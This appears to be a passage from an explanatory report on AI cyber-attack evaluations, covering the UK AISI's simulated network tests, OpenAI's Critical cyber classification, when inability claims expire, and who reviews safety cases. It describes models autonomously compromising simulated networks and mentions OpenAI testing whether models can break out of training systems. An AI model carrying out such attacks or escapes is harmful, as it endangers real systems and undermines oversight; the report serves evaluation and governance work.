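AISI's best-known test of whole attacks is The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the network has about 20 machines, and the model starts without a password and has to reach a protected database. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

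OpenAI classifies its models by their cyber abilities under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" model could create unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

Under the conditions OpenAI set out in September 2026, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

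| Month in 2026 | AISI's simulated networks | OpenAI's cyber classification |
|---|---|---|
| February | – | GPT-5.3-Codex: High, as a precaution |
| April | The Last Ones: Claude Opus 4.6 averages 16 of 32 steps; Claude Mythos Preview averages 22 and finishes in 3 of 10 attempts | – |
| May | The Last Ones: a newer version of Mythos Preview finishes in 6 of 10 attempts | – |
| August | – | Astra: OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical |
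| September | – | GPT-6 Astra: Critical |
| December | Zero Energy, a harder network: GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in 12 of 12 attempts | – |

The average number of steps a model completes is a poor measure of how close it is to a successful attack. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, only halfway, which could have been mistaken for a comfortable margin. Mythos Preview averaged just six more steps and took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts. A developer who had used the Opus 4.6 result to argue that its models couldn't complete such an attack would have been wrong about Mythos Preview.

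The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weaker evidence of improvement, because a difference that small could easily be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. AISI concludes that a later version of the same model can be significantly more capable, so an inability claim has to specify the exact version tested.

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have triggered an alarm. In April, AISI could say only that Mythos Preview was able to attack small, poorly defended networks that the model had already entered.

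The threshold in Goemans and colleagues' example was also becoming outdated. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025. By February 2026, every leading model could solve all of AISI's basic tasks, according to The Decoder. Solving a task alone differs from helping a person solve it, but a non-expert can hand the task to the model.

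### What OpenAI did when it could no longer claim inability

In February and August, OpenAI acted before it had proof of the more dangerous ability. This is a sensible way to apply an inability argument, because the developer must show that the model lacks the ability, and doubt counts against that claim.

The August decision slowed OpenAI's work and raised its computing costs. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept many of the model's training and testing jobs on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. A new monitoring system added an estimated 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covered. OpenAI needed these control measures because it could no longer rely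 on the model being incapable of harm.

Before the release, an outside company, Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all its simulated network attacks, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it observed no successful attacks on fully hardened (strongly protected) targets. OpenAI could have used that last finding to argue for a lower classification.

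AISI's later results suggest that OpenAI was right to choose the higher classification. On 1 December, AISI published its tests on Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro, reports AISI's view that the models' behaviour supports the Critical classification.

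Twelve successes in 12 attempts also provide more certainty than 12 failures would. At 95 per cent confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate in this test is at least 78 per cent. A single success refutes a claim that a model can't do something, but supporting that claim takes many failures in good tests.

However, Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and no security staff were watching the network. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off as well. The result shows that the models can break into a fairly well-protected network under these conditions, but not that a customer could use the public version to do so.

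The attacks were cheap, with a typical run costing $168 and taking 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If testers had stopped GPT-6 Astra after a day, they would probably have recorded most of its runs as failures.

### When an inability claim should expire

A claim that one fixed model cannot do a harmful task weakens as people find better ways to use or retrain that model. It does not weaken just because a newer model is released. Opus 4.6, for example, did not become more capable when Anthropic released Mythos Preview. The same claim about a company's product can suddenly become false if the company replaces the model behind it, and a claim about AI in general becomes false as soon as any developer releases a model that can do the task.

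A developer can use the rate of progress to estimate how long a general claim will last. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, based on how long human experts take. If this length doubles at a steady rate, then

time left = doubling time × log₂(dangerous length ÷ present length)

AISI estimated the task length at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. Suppose a developer considered eight-hour tasks dangerous. Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or about 4.9 doublings. At the eight-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, the claim would have lasted about 39 months. At the 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026, it would have lasted about 23 months.

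Mythos Preview reached that level much sooner. By May 2026, less than eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, it was completing all six of AISI's tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, under the same token limit. Six tasks is a small sample, and AISI had few human completion times to compare them with. Still, an expiry date based on either trend would have been more than a year too late.

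AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was wrong in the same direction. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. An expiry date should therefore be much earlier than the forecast, and a developer should also retest whenever something happens that could make the claim false:

- The developer changes or fine-tunes the model, even if it keeps the same name.
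- Someone gives the model new tools or a much larger computing budget.
- The model passes an easier version of the test.
- A comparable model unexpectedly passes the full test.

Clymer and colleagues limit a safety case to a deployment window, after which the developer needs a new assessment to keep the system in use. They also want auditors to withdraw approval as soon as new evidence undermines the case. Goemans and colleagues require a written procedure for revising the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that engineers in safety-critical industries maintain a safety case from early development until they take the system out of service.

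Organisations that rely on these claims also need to review their own assessments. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises them to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, at which point OpenAI's access controls will no longer keep that ability from attackers.

### OpenAI's plans for safety cases

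OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* focus on training models to behave well, containing them and monitoring what they do. They call for developers to keep records that nobody can alter and to pause a training run automatically when staff don't respond to a serious alert. These measures make sense for models that already have dangerous abilities, but the article notes that the guidelines don't cover how a model is used after training, inside or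 outside the company.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. OpenAI also has its strongest models try to break out of the offline systems it uses for training. If they fail, the same questions about effort and margin arise as with an inability claim, because a stronger model might succeed.

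Under OpenAI's proposal, several of its senior managers would examine each safety case, and any one of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The research managers responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. Individual vetoes make it harder for the majority to ignore a concern, but the reviewers all work for a company that benefits from finishing the model. The November post adds possible review by an internal advisory group and oversight by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is further from the training team but still part of the organisation.

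Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies prove their safeguards are sufficient before a model crosses each agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, says the thresholds would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI publishes, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the thresholds.

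### Who could check a safety case

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer a common vocabulary that would make safety cases easier to compare. They distinguish claims based on assertions, constraints and capabilities, and allow a single safety case to combine them. "The model cannot perform this attack" is most naturally a capability claim. They also classify arguments (for example, as demonstrations, comparisons or risk assessments) and evidence, such as experiments, expert opinion, formal proofs and records from actual use.

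These labels can help a reviewer notice when the evidence doesn't match the claim. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't carry out an attack but offer only a comparison with an older model. That comparison supports a different claim, that the new model is no more dangerous than the older one. The labels don't show whether the tests were hard enough.

Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check whether each safety case is complete, whether its evidence is authentic and whether its controls still work. AISI and Irregular already do an important part of this work by testing some models for developers. But AISI is not a regulator, and testing a model is different from deciding whether the whole safety case justifies releasing it.

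Clymer and colleagues propose paying independent experts to write a "risk case", the strongest argument that the system is dangerous. A regulator would consider both sides, much as a court does. The idea comes partly from Haddon-Cave, who investigated the crash of a British military aircraft and recommended that safety cases focus more on how a system could fail. A reviewer who reads only the developer's argument can easily overlook an attack it doesn't mention, whereas experts writing a risk case have a reason to look for one.

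Lee and colleagues also propose a registry of approved safety cases and changes to them. They point out that a company whose product uses someone else's model may not know when that model changes. If the pharmacy's supplier updated the chatbot's model overnight, the pharmacy could check a public registry to see whether the approved safety case covered the new version.
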